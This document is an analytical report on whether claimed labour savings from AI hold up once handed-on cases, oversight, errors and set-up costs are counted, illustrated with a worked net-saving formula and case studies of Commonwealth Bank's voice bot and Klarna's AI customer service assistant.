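# AI adopted to cut costs: whether the savings survive errors, rework and oversight

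## What a claimed saving includes and what it leaves out

One reason companies and governments adopt artificial intelligence (AI) is to spend less on labour. They expect to pay fewer people for the same work when an AI system answers customers' calls, inspects parts on a production line, drafts a report or works out who owes the state money. Managers often announce the expected saving before anyone has measured how well the system does the job. By the time someone has measured it, staff may have left and next year's budget may already include the saving.

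The announced figure is often the headline saving, which is the number of automated cases multiplied by what a person used to cost per case. The organisation keeps the net saving, which is the baseline minus every cost of the new arrangement, including checking, errors and set-up. The baseline is what the same work would have cost, at the same quality, without the AI system.

Outsiders can compare the two figures in only a few cases, including a voice bot at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, customer service at the payments company Klarna, quality checks at Ford, a government report by Deloitte Australia, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme Robodebt, and software teams that write code with AI. The date and the kind of system matter in each case. Models have improved fast, so a failure in 2025 is weak evidence about what a 2026 model would do.

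### Fitness for purpose

A system is fit for purpose if it does its task to the required standard in the conditions where people use it. A program that sorts insurance claims correctly from typed forms may fail on the handwritten ones an office receives. A program that is right 95% of the time may be accurate enough to route emails but not to pay benefits.

Standards bodies and regulators use much the same idea. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, adopts an international definition of validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. It defines accuracy more narrowly, as how close results come to the true values. In the EU's AI Act, "performance" means a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which includes the context and conditions of use, according to the European Commission's *Article 3*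 page. Even "accuracy" in the Act refers to whether the system can do the task its makers designed it for, whatever its statistical score, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026).

Under the European wording, the provider states a system's intended purpose in its instructions and sales material. An office that buys the system to cut costs has its own purpose and standard, and the system can do everything the seller promised and still not meet them.

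Sellers also quote scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. About 41 per cent relied at least partly on constructed tasks, such as questions about fictional conversations. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A high score on most of these benchmarks is therefore decent evidence of how a model handles the test items, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle an office's caseload.

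*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, July 2026) tested four models, each with three set-ups, on six document tasks of the kind that financial firms do daily, such as extracting terms from fund documents. Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed a demonstration, which required getting one case entirely right once. Only 32 met the production standard, which required 99 per cent accuracy across all cases and repeats, the same answer to the same input, citations that occur in the source, and stated confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. Inaccuracy contributed to 22 of the 25 failures that the demonstration missed. The other three combinations were accurate enough but failed because they answered identical input differently on different runs.

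Ahuja set the production standard personally, and another firm might reasonably set a lower one. The documents were mostly synthetic and cleaner than real ones, which makes the models look better than they would in practice. Average scores can also mislead an office choosing a model to reconcile account balances. One freely downloadable model scored 93 per cent across all six tasks but only 32 per cent on reconciliation.

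Customer satisfaction is a separate measure, and most customers never supply it. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) covers 8,880 support conversations at a consumer-goods firm, of which 537, about 6 per cent, ended with a rating. The rated conversations averaged 3.62 on a five-point scale, but when a language model estimated satisfaction from the transcripts of all the conversations, the average was 2.91. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) covers 70,450 conversations at a fundraising platform. Customers rated 5.55 per cent of them, and 2,755 of the 3,911 ratings were the top mark. The largest group in that study was customers whom the model judged satisfied but who were still reporting a problem the company could fix.

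Both studies come from Dimension Labs, whose platform produced the estimates. The estimates correlate only moderately with customers' own ratings (about 0.65 and 0.47), so the 2.91 is a rough figure. However, the roughly 94% of customers who did not answer the survey were counted directly, and that share is large enough to make a survey average a poor test of whether a system does its job. A customer can also enjoy the chat and still call again the next week about the same refund, which gives the company a second case to pay for.

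### How systems fail their purpose

The best-known attempt to classify such failures is *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Raji, Kumar and colleagues. They argued that regulators, scholars and the press debated the ethics of AI systems while assuming that the systems worked, which they often did not. They considered defining functionality as fitness for a product's intended use, but found this useful but incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. Instead, they derived four classes from 283 reported failures between 2012 and 2021.

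- **Impossible tasks.** No system can succeed, because the data have no sound connection to what the buyer wants to know. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper that claimed to infer criminality from people's faces.
- **Engineering failures.** The task is possible but the builders do it badly. Idaho built a formula to set limits on Medicaid help for people with disabilities, after discarding two thirds of its historical records because of data-entry errors and entries that made no sense.
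- **Failures after deployment.** The system meets conditions its makers did not prepare it for. A language model in Google's search engine could not cope with negation, and answered a query about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do.
- **Communication failures.** Somebody misstates what the product can do. The start-up ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping to small businesses, but former employees described dozens of accountants doing most of it by hand. Some customers got books full of errors and had to hire accountants again.

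This argument dates from 2022 and concerns systems of the preceding decade. Its examples were chosen because they were failures, so their number does not show how often AI systems failed, even then. Current models can also do many tasks that those systems could not. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work from 44 occupations, experts compared models' output with that of human professionals without knowing which was which. They judged 47.6 per cent of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, to be at least as good as the human version, and later models are stronger.

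Better models help least where the fault lies outside the model. Corrupt records would still spoil a benefits formula in 2026, as they did in Idaho, and a face still contains no information about guilt. When the subject is money, one part of the 2022 argument by Raji and colleagues needs revising. They treat function as a threshold, so if a product does not work, nobody needs to weigh its costs and benefits. Most of the difficult disputes over savings concern systems above that threshold. These systems do most of the task, but it is unclear how much the rest costs.

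### The net saving as a sum

One identity covers all the cases, whatever the industry:

*N* = *B* − (*A* + *H* + *V* + *E* + *F*)

*N* is the net saving and *B* the baseline. The terms in the bracket are the costs of the new arrangement, over the same period and for the same volume of work:

- *A* is the running cost, such as licence fees and computing.
- *H* is the cost of handed-on cases, meaning cases the system cannot finish and passes to a person.
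- *V* is the oversight cost: what it costs to check, sample, audit and supervise the system's work.
- *E* covers rework, which is time spent correcting or redoing the system's output, together with escaped errors, the mistakes that pass all checks and reach a customer, client or the public.
- *F* is the cost of set-up and of reversal, for instance integrating the software, retraining staff, or rehiring them if the project fails.

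A hypothetical office handles 100,000 cases a year at $6 each. It buys an AI system that completes 70,000 of them and passes the other 30,000 to staff. The system takes the easy cases, so the remaining ones are harder and cost $8 each to handle. The office checks a tenth of the automated cases. Four per cent of the automated cases go wrong, at an average cost of $40 each.

| Term | Calculation | Dollars a year |
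|---|---|---|
| *B*, baseline | 100,000 × $6 | 600,000 |
| *A*, running cost | 70,000 × $0.50 | 35,000 |
| *H*, handed-on cases | 30,000 × $8 | 240,000 |
| *V*, oversight | 7,000 × $3 | 21,000 |
| *E*, rework and escaped errors | 2,800 × $40 | 112,000 |
| *F*, set-up, spread over several years | fixed sum | 80,000 |
| *N*, net saving | 600,000 − 488,000 | 112,000 |

The headline saving is 70,000 × $6, or $420,000. The net saving is $112,000, a little over a quarter of that. Errors account for the largest part of the difference, followed by set-up. The extra cost of the 30,000 handed-on cases is easy to overlook because staff were already dealing with them. Each now costs $8 instead of $6, which adds $60,000.

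The office still saves money, but the amount depends heavily on a few inputs, above all the error rate. If 8 per cent of automated cases went wrong instead of 4, the net saving would be zero, so 8 per cent is this office's break-even error rate.

The amount of checking matters nearly as much. In Ahuja's experiment, reviewers would have had to inspect all the output from a plain set-up because it gave no indication of its confidence. When the set-up had to cite sources and state its confidence, the share of output needing inspection fell to 49 per cent, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1 per cent tolerance in 17 of 20 combinations. If the invented office had to check every automated case at $3 each, oversight would cost $210,000 and the office would lose $77,000 a year. Full checking would presumably catch errors too, but even if it removed all $112,000 of error costs, the net saving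 would be only $35,000.

Finance departments also distinguish cashable savings, which lower actual spending, from time freed on paper. Organisations often express automated work in full-time equivalents, each being the work of one full-time employee. Suppose the office employs ten clerks, each of whom costs $60,000 and handles 10,000 cases a year. The 70,000 automated cases then count as seven full-time equivalents, and the office might well announce that AI does the work of seven people. But the harder cases left to the clerks take a third longer than the old average, so they need four clerks instead of three, and checking takes up about a third of another post. The office can therefore remove between five and six posts, before counting any time spent correcting errors. If it keeps all the clerks and they just have less to do, none of the saving is cashable.

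### The same arithmetic on professional work

The saving in a well-known claim about AI and office work shrinks in the same way. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported OpenAI's finding that leading models could complete the GDPval tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. Axios pointed out that those figures were based only on the models' running time and billing rates. In the identity, they compare *B* with *A*.

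Patwardhan and colleagues give a fuller calculation in their appendix. An average task took an expert 404 minutes, worth $361 at median wages. Running GPT-5 on it cost less than a dollar, which makes the model 474 times cheaper. But somebody has to read what the model produces, and that took an expert 109 minutes on average, worth $86. GPT-5's version beat the human one 39 per cent of the time. If the expert reviews every output and does the task over in the other 61 per cent of cases, the expected cost is

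$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

and the advantage falls from 474 times to 1.18 times. Letting the model try repeatedly before the expert steps in raises it to 1.63 times. For the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5 per cent of comparisons, the single-try figure is 0.90. That model was over 5,000 times cheaper to run than an expert and more expensive to use.

The method understates the saving by assuming that an expert redoes every task on which the model did not win outright. When other experts graded a set of GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human version, and many offices would use such work. The method also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, a label the graders gave to roughly 3 per cent of the failures, and this overstates the saving. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and a higher win rate improves the ratio directly, but only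 up to a point. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that if an expert reviews every output, review time alone would limit GPT-5 to a 3.6-fold speed-up even if its work were perfect.

The choice of baseline can change the result as much as any cost. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on 220 GDPval tasks and measured the value of the output, less the cost of running the model, per unit of energy. For GLM 5.2, a 2026 model, that return fell by 70 per cent when they changed the baseline from an expert working alone to one using AI. The model's output, running cost and energy use were the same in both comparisons. The experts using AI needed about 23 per cent less time than those working alone, and the model matched their work only about half as often.

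An AI judge made these comparisons. It agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 they also graded, so the exact percentage should be treated with some caution. The direction is unsurprising. In an office where staff already use a chatbot, the work costs less than it did before chatbots, so a vendor who quotes the older cost per case overstates *B*.

### Why the missing costs arrive late

On the day an office signs the contract, it knows the price of the software and can multiply the number of cases by $6. Over the following weeks it learns how many cases come back to staff and how hard they are. The cost of errors can take far longer to appear, because a wrong decision costs the office nothing until somebody notices it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical model of automation, treats the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result as separate quantities.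 It lists shortening the delay before feedback as one way to make more work verifiable.

Lijo illustrates the delay with two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a brief that would take ninety minutes by hand. One checks the figures against company filings, corrects two of them and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Anyone timing them would credit the careless analyst with saving 28 more minutes. But the two wrong figures are still in that analyst's brief, and whoever finds them will have to spend time correcting them later. Lijo calls the timing approach the stopwatch view and contrasts it with a ledger view, which follows the work until someone has used it.

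People may check less after early success, which can make the delay worse. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-drafted briefs containing nine figures each. When the reviewer was told that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. With the true error rate, it let none through. The experiment was small and involved no human reviewers, so it is only suggestive about offices. Offices still have a clear incentive to check less. If the invented office stopped checking, it would book a $21,000 saving at once. Only 525 additional errors, fewer than one in a hundred automated cases, would cancel that gain, and they would turn up in a later quarter.

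The costs that a claimed saving leaves out would probably appear in another department's accounts. The team that buys the system typically pays for the licence and set-up. Harder cases raise the wage bill of whoever runs the front line, compliance handles audits, and customer relations or the lawyers deal with refunds and complaints. A manager who reports the saving in good faith may never see all these figures together.

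Some of the cost falls on people outside the organisation. Raji and colleagues describe Michigan's MIDAS system, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment-benefit fraud. One of the people it flagged, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. An agency that counts only its own spending would record none of his losses in *E* unless a court or compensation scheme made it pay for them.

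A buyer also cannot count on recovering its own losses from the seller. US law implies a warranty of fitness when a seller knows the buyer's particular purpose and the buyer relies on the seller's judgement. But according to Raji and colleagues, damages for breaching that warranty stay close to the value of the sale. If the hypothetical office paid its whole $35,000 running cost to a vendor, damages of that size would cover less than a third of the cost of one year's errors.

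## Commonwealth Bank of Australia: a voice bot and 45 call centre jobs

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, put a voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. In late July it declared 45 customer service roles redundant. On 21 August it reversed the decision and apologised. The bank had linked the job cuts to one system and a stated number of calls, so outsiders can at least check whether its figures are consistent.

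### From launch to reversal

The bot answered incoming calls before a person did. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* describes a triage system that worked out what the caller wanted, handled simple requests and passed the call to a suitable specialist if necessary. Its tasks were identification, verification and balance checks, according to MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable*, which relays reporting by the Australian Financial Review. A person still has to handle each call the bot passes on, so only the calls it finishes reduce the number left for staff.

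The job cuts became public through the Finance Sector Union, which represents bank employees. Its 28 July 2025 notice to members, *Voice bot to replace CBA jobs*, put the total at 90 roles, 45 of which the bot was to replace. The rest included messaging specialists, whose work the bank's staff in India also did. Lahiri reported for Reuters that the bank had confirmed the 45 cuts, was still consulting on the affected roles and denied sending jobs offshore. The union took a dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

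The bank backed down after a three-week review, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. The bank confirmed in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* that staff could stay in their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave. The commission had listed its next hearing for 25 August, four days after the reversal became public.

### Whose facts are whose

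The figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week comes from the bank, and press accounts disagree about whether it was a forecast or a result. In July, MPA presented it as a reduction the bot had already made. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* similarly reports that the bank told the union AI had been reducing calls to human staff. In August, The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) described the figure as a reduction the bank had expected.

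The first contrary evidence came from the Finance Sector Union. In its August notice, *WIN*, the union said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and had told team leaders to answer phones. It also accused the bank of refusing to be open about call volumes. The bank later conceded that calls had risen, according to an Australian Financial Review report cited in The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. Neither side's public statements include weekly call counts, so the size of the increase is unknown.

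The two sides also explain the mistake differently. In a statement printed in Information Age's *CBA reverses AI driven job cuts admits error*, the bank said its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", but it did not name them. The union says management admitted that it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months. That is a plausible reading of the bank's phrase, but it is the union's paraphrase of a private admission.

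### Whether 2,000 calls amount to 45 jobs

Neither side published a calculation that turns 2,000 calls into 45 roles. A rough one needs two assumptions, the length of a call and the hours a full-time employee spends on calls. At ten minutes each, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours a week. If each employee spends 28 hours a week on calls, with the rest going on breaks, training and other work, that is the work of about 12 full-time staff. The result depends on the assumed length of the call:

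| Assumed length of each call | Hours a week for 2,000 calls | Full-time staff at 28 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 133 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 333 | 12 |
| 20 minutes | 667 | 24 |
| 38 minutes | 1,267 | 45 |

Balance checks are probably among the shortest calls a bank receives, so 12 is more likely too high than too low.

The size of the call centre gives a second estimate. A 2026 case study by Microsoft, which supplied the bank's new contact-centre platform, puts the traffic at 50,000 phone calls a day. That is 250,000 to 350,000 a week, depending on how busy the weekends are, and the 2,000 calls that the bot removed are 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of it. MPA counted roughly 3,000 call centre workers, and the same share of them is 17 to 24 people, assuming those calls were of average length. Both estimates leave a large part of the 45 roles unexplained.

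Shorter calls might explain the remainder. If the bot has already established who is calling and why, the employee who picks up can start on the problem. Saving ten seconds on each of 350,000 calls would free about 970 hours a week, or 35 full-time staff. Together with the 12 from the removed calls, that would roughly account for the 45. The bank may have assumed something like this, although no public statement mentions it. But if the bot sent enough callers to the wrong specialist to add ten seconds to the average call, the extra time would occupy 35 more people. Even if the bot freed 12 staff by removing all 2,000 calls, the bank would then need about 23 more people than before.

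Some of the 45 may not have been answering phones. Kathryn Sullivan, one of the 45, had worked at the bank for 25 years. She had spent the previous few years on secondment to a team that wrote scripts and procedures for the bank's messaging system, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA’s AI debacle a case study in what not to do*. The bank launched a generative AI chatbot in November 2024, and the work of building such a system shrinks once it is running. Some press accounts conflate the chatbot with the voice bot, which makes the 45 roles look more alike than they may have been.

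The bank was already cutting customer service jobs before it introduced the voice bot. HR Leader reported a cut of 163 in May 2025, a month before the launch. The Finance Sector Union suspected offshoring, and pointed out in *‘A shameful act’: CBA replacing jobs with AI and offshoring to India* that the bank's workforce in India had almost doubled to 5,630 between 2022 and 2024. This does not show that the 45 roles went to India, which the bank denied. But a company that is already reducing staff has several reasons to remove a role, and it can attribute the whole reduction to whichever reason sounds best.

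### Why staff were busier after the launch

The three explanations offered are that the bot failed, that demand rose for other reasons, and that the bank cut staff before it knew the results. All three could be true, and the public evidence is stronger for some than for others.

ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* argued that the bot had not delivered the reduction in calls. The rise in total calls does not prove this, because a 1 per cent increase in demand would add 2,500 to 3,500 calls a week, more than the bot was supposed to remove. The bot could have worked exactly as the bank claimed while staff got busier. Proving that it failed would require figures on how many calls it finished, how many it misrouted and how many customers rang back, none of which are public.

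There is no public proof that the bot succeeded either. The bank did not say how it calculated its figure, and the union says the evidence in the Fair Work dispute contradicted it. The bank withdrew the cuts before the August hearing, so there is no independent finding on the call data from that hearing.

The case for rising demand is better but incomplete. If the union has reported management's admission accurately, managers knew that calls were increasing and expected the increase to pass. Nobody has said publicly what caused the increase. Some of the extra calls could have come from customers the bot had failed to help. Overtime could also have had causes unrelated to call volumes, since the bank had just cut 163 customer service jobs and told iTnews in July that it had about 220 open frontline roles in its retail division. It is unclear how many of those roles were in the call centre.

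The explanation that the bank cut the jobs too early has the strongest support, mostly because of the dates. The bot had run for at most eight weeks when the bank announced the redundancies, and the bank abandoned them less than four weeks later. The bank also said it had erred in assessing whether it needed the roles. Investing.com's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), another summary of the Australian Financial Review's report, says the bank admitted underestimating its staffing needs. That admission concerns the bank's planning and would hold whether or not the bot worked.

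### Cutting staff on a forecast

Even if the 2,000 calls were a measurement rather than a prediction, the bank still had to make a forecast, because redundancies are meant to be permanent. With eight good weeks of data, it would still have had to predict that the bot would keep removing calls and that customers would not start making more. The second prediction appears to have been wrong. The number of calls a bot finishes is also a poor guide to staffing by itself, because the bank needs enough people for the calls that remain.

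Keeping all 45 roles for another three months would have meant paying for about 11 person-years of unneeded work if none of them were necessary, or three person-years if only 12 were unnecessary. But the bank ended up keeping the roles anyway. It also spent management time on a review and a tribunal dispute, and offered exit payments to people whose jobs it turned out to need. These costs of reversal count against any savings. The bank has not published them, or the cost of the bot or the overtime, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the project saved or lost money.

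The bank could probably have cut 45 jobs from a call centre this large without redundancies. If one in ten of its 3,000 workers leaves in a normal year, an assumption that may be low, 45 would leave in about eight weeks. The bank could have stopped replacing them, monitored the call queues, and started hiring again if calls kept rising. The delay would matter only if the bank needed the saving within the quarter, and the experienced staff would still be in place if the forecast was wrong.

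### AI and staffing at the bank in 2026

The bank continued to expand its use of AI after the reversal. In February 2026 it published a report on how it adopts the technology. The announcement, Commonwealth Bank's *CommBank releases Australian-first report outlining how it is adopting AI* (2026), lists ongoing monitoring and annual reviews of AI systems among its safeguards, but includes no results for the voice bot and no rule on how long a system must run before the bank cuts jobs because of it. The bank has also been testing a more ambitious customer-facing assistant, which Michael West Media's *Aussie bank quietly testing customer AI ‘companion’* describes as a guide that can help a customer make and follow a savings plan.

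The bank's customer service system has also changed. Microsoft, which supplies the technology, describes a central AI agent that interprets each request and sends it to another AI tool or to a person. Staff receive a summary of the conversation when they take over. This system is far broader than a bot that checks balances, so the 2025 episode is weak evidence about how well it works. Microsoft says about 84.6 per cent of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were resolved without leaving the messaging channel. That figure is hard to interpret because it comes from the supplier and has no published definition of "resolved", so customers who gave up might be counted. Microsoft gives no equivalent figure for voice, which the bank's head of engineering, Shashank Verma, includes in "the next scaling challenge".

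The job cuts have since become much larger. The bank cut about 300 jobs early in 2026, mostly in technology, and announced another 176 technology and engineering cuts in July. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that the union revealed a further 172 in September, which by its count took the year's total above 1,000. The bank replied that more than 500 people whose roles it cut had moved into other jobs there. If both figures are right, the bank still pays about half of the people affected, so the number of roles cut overstates the cash saved, except where those people filled vacancies the bank would otherwise have hired for.

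The chief executives of Australia's four largest banks were due before a parliamentary committee on 12 and 13 November 2026, with much of the questioning expected to be about AI and offshoring. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Ed Husic, wondering whether directors' insurance would cover boards that had not thought through the consequences of using AI. Commonwealth Bank described its September cuts as part of "structural and operational" changes. It had tied the cut of 45 roles to a particular AI system and a measured fall in work, but it did not do this for the September cuts, so outsiders have less to check.

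## Klarna: cheaper customer service and the question of quality

Klarna is a Swedish payments company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. In early 2024 it moved most of its customer service chats to an AI assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Unlike Commonwealth Bank, which dropped its job cuts within a month, Klarna has kept its assistant and now uses it for more work. The company has published enough cost figures for outsiders to check part of the saving, but much less about quality.

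### The claims of February 2024

In a press release reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, Klarna said that its assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 per cent, and that customers now finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. The company expected the assistant to improve that year's profit by $40 million, according to Hogg (2024), in *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*.

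Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained the $40 million in a CBS News interview, *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. It was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted to pay outside customer service firms that year and what it now expected to pay them. On that description, the figure leaves out the cost of setting up and running the assistant, and of any checking, so it is larger than the net saving. A generous budget would also have made the saving look bigger.

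Klarna could at least turn the saving into lower spending. A company that buys customer service from suppliers can cut its bill by ordering less, without making anyone redundant. It can also order more if its forecast turns out to be wrong, so a mistake is easier to reverse than it was for Commonwealth Bank.

### How 2.3 million chats become 700 agents

The calculation behind a full-time-equivalent figure is the one applied above to Commonwealth Bank's calls: cases multiplied by staff time per case, divided by the hours an employee spends on cases. Klarna published only the number of cases. If an agent again spends 28 hours a week on them, or about 121 hours a month, the result depends on staff time per chat as follows:

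| Staff time per chat | Hours a month for 2.3 million chats | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 77,000 | 630 |
| 2.2 minutes | 84,000 | 700 |
| 4 minutes | 153,000 | 1,270 |
| 11 minutes | 422,000 | 3,480 |

Klarna's figure of 700 agents therefore implies a little over two minutes of staff time per chat. The 11 minutes in the press release is probably the time a customer spent in the chat. It cannot be staff time, because the assistant would then have replaced more agents than Klarna used in total. Human agents often handle several chats at once, so a chat can last 11 minutes but take only two or three minutes of an agent's time.

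Klarna's calculation may also fail to account for some conversations. An assistant that answers instantly at any hour probably attracts questions that customers would otherwise have looked up themselves. Other conversations would have ended up with a person anyway. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried the assistant in 2024, found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to human support, according to Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*. He praised it, though, for not making things up. The press release counts conversations the assistant "had", which could include those it passed to a person.

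In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the assistant handled 1.3 million "errands" a month, the work of about 800 people. That works out to 1,625 cases per person a month, compared with almost 3,300 in 2024. At the 2024 rate, 1.3 million cases would be the work of about 400 people.

One explanation is that the cases had become harder. Klarna said the assistant could now tell customers why the company had refused them a service, which it could not do at launch. An errand may also include more than one conversation, since a customer might need two or three chats to settle a problem. Klarna has not published its method, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise from 700 to 800 reflects extra work and how much reflects a change in counting.

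### How many jobs went

Even an accurate full-time-equivalent figure does not show how many people lost their jobs, because it measures the amount of work. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna had needed 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. He said they all worked for outside suppliers. Those suppliers employed 200,000 people, and he expected the agents to move to other clients, according to ITPro's *Klarna’s AI assistant is doing the work of 700 people*. He later said that nobody had lost a job. The suppliers would know whether that is true, but they have not said publicly what happened to the agents.

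The assistant took two-thirds of the chats, but by Klarna's own count this removed less than a quarter of the work (700 of 3,000 agents). On the same figures, the remaining 2,300 agents handled about 1.15 million chats a month, or 500 each, less than a sixth of the 3,300 per agent implied for the work the assistant took over. The comparison is rough, and because some agents presumably answered phone calls and emails as well, it overstates the gap in difficulty. Still, the assistant clearly took the quick cases, so Klarna needed far more than the 1,000 agents that "two-thirds of chats" might suggest.

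Klarna's own workforce, not counting outsourced agents, also shrank from 5,527 in December 2022 to 3,422 in December 2024, Kantrowitz reported. In PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO*, Siemiatkowski said AI was not the only reason. The company had stopped hiring, and 15 to 20 per cent of its staff left each year. It had also laid off about 800 people in 2022, before the assistant existed, and he said none of them were customer service agents.

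### From 32 cents to 19 cents

The best evidence of a saving is in Klarna's accounts. Customer service costs fell by 40 per cent, from $0.32 per transaction in the first quarter of 2023 to $0.19 in the first quarter of 2025, according to company results reported by CX Dive (2025). Some of the fall may have come before the assistant's launch, which was about a year into that period. An AI tool that Klarna had already given its agents to speed up their work may also have contributed.

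A rough calculation suggests that the assistant accounts for less than half of the fall in cost per transaction. Klarna spent $51 million on customer service and operations in the first quarter of 2025, which at $0.19 each covers about 268 million transactions. The same transactions would have cost $86 million at the 2023 rate, so the lower rate saved about $35 million a quarter, or $140 million a year. But in November 2025 Klarna credited the assistant with saving $60 million. Unless Klarna understated that figure, something else must explain the rest.

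One possible explanation for the lower cost per transaction is that customers are making more purchases that rarely lead to a question, even if each question costs as much to answer as before. Klarna has been moving into everyday spending, and its payment card accounted for 15 per cent of all its transactions by October 2025, according to its third-quarter results (Klarna, 2025). If none of those card purchases had led to an inquiry, the cost per remaining transaction that quarter would have been about 20 cents, much the same as in early 2025. This is an extreme case, because some card purchases do lead to inquiries, but it shows how much a change in what customers buy can affect the cost per transaction.

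Some costs may also be recorded elsewhere in the accounts. Klarna may count the engineers who maintain the assistant and the fees for the model behind it as technology spending, which rose from $107 million to $123 million between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. Klarna develops many other products, so most of that increase may be unrelated to customer service. The accounts don't include customers' own time, and someone who spends twenty minutes trying to get past the assistant costs Klarna almost nothing.

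Klarna's customer service and operations costs have since grown again as the company has expanded, reaching $58 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from $51 million a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). The cost per transaction in the table's last two rows is estimated from the daily transactions that Klarna states, and the daily transactions in the first row are the figure implied above.

| Quarter | Customer service and operations | Change on a year earlier | Transactions a day | Cost per transaction |
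|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $51 million | −11% | 3.0 million | 19 cents |
| Q3 2025 | $53 million | +20% | 3.4 million | about 17 cents |
| Q2 2026 | $58 million | +14% | 3.8 million | about 17 cents |

Klarna's saving can persist even as its customer service bill rises, because the cost of service without AI would also have grown with the business. The value of purchases through Klarna rose by 23 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and by 18 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, both somewhat faster than the service bill. But most of the improvement seems to have come before the middle of 2025, and costs have since grown roughly in line with transactions.

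### The admission of May 2025

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how the company organised its service, and that the result was "lower quality". He may have meant the AI assistant, the outsourced human agents or the whole arrangement. Ivanova and many other journalists took him to mean the assistant, but he went on to say that Klarna should invest in the quality of its human support, which it was then buying from outside suppliers. On any of these readings, he was conceding that part of the saving had come from worse service. The baseline for measuring savings assumes the same quality, so that part should not count as a saving.

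Klarna then began recruiting its own agents, two of whom had started when the interview appeared. They could choose their hours and work from anywhere in Sweden, in what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup". He hoped the scheme would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna still outsourced, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. The new staff were therefore meant to take over work from other people, not from the AI assistant. He also promised that customers could always reach a human, an option he had already told CBS News in 2024 was important to keep.

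Later stories about Klarna's gig agents are based on this interview and a 2026 conversation on the podcast 20VC. According to CX Dive, Siemiatkowski said on the podcast that Klarna was recruiting agents from its most enthusiastic customers and that satisfaction with them was "through the roof". He described AI as the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact as the "VIP experience". Without a headcount or a satisfaction score, it is hard to say whether the gig agents provide a large part of Klarna's service or are still close to a pilot.

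Agents in the pilot started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably an hour, which comes to about $74,000 for 1,800 hours a year. Klarna's forecast of $40 million for 700 agents implies that an outsourced agent cost about $57,000. If Klarna replaced 2,000 outsourced agents at the pilot's rate, it would pay about $34 million more a year, which would use up most of the $40 million. The real difference could be much smaller, because Klarna would probably pay less outside Sweden and better agents might need less time per case.

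### Whether the experiment failed

The figure of 700 in reports about Klarna was a measure of work, and the agents who had done that work were on other companies' payrolls. In the popular account, however, Klarna fired 700 people, found that AI could not do their jobs and hired humans again. CX Dive wrote in May 2025 that the company had gone "all in on AI, laid off workers and paused hiring" a year earlier. A Polish article by Chum (2026) is headlined *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna fired 700 workers").

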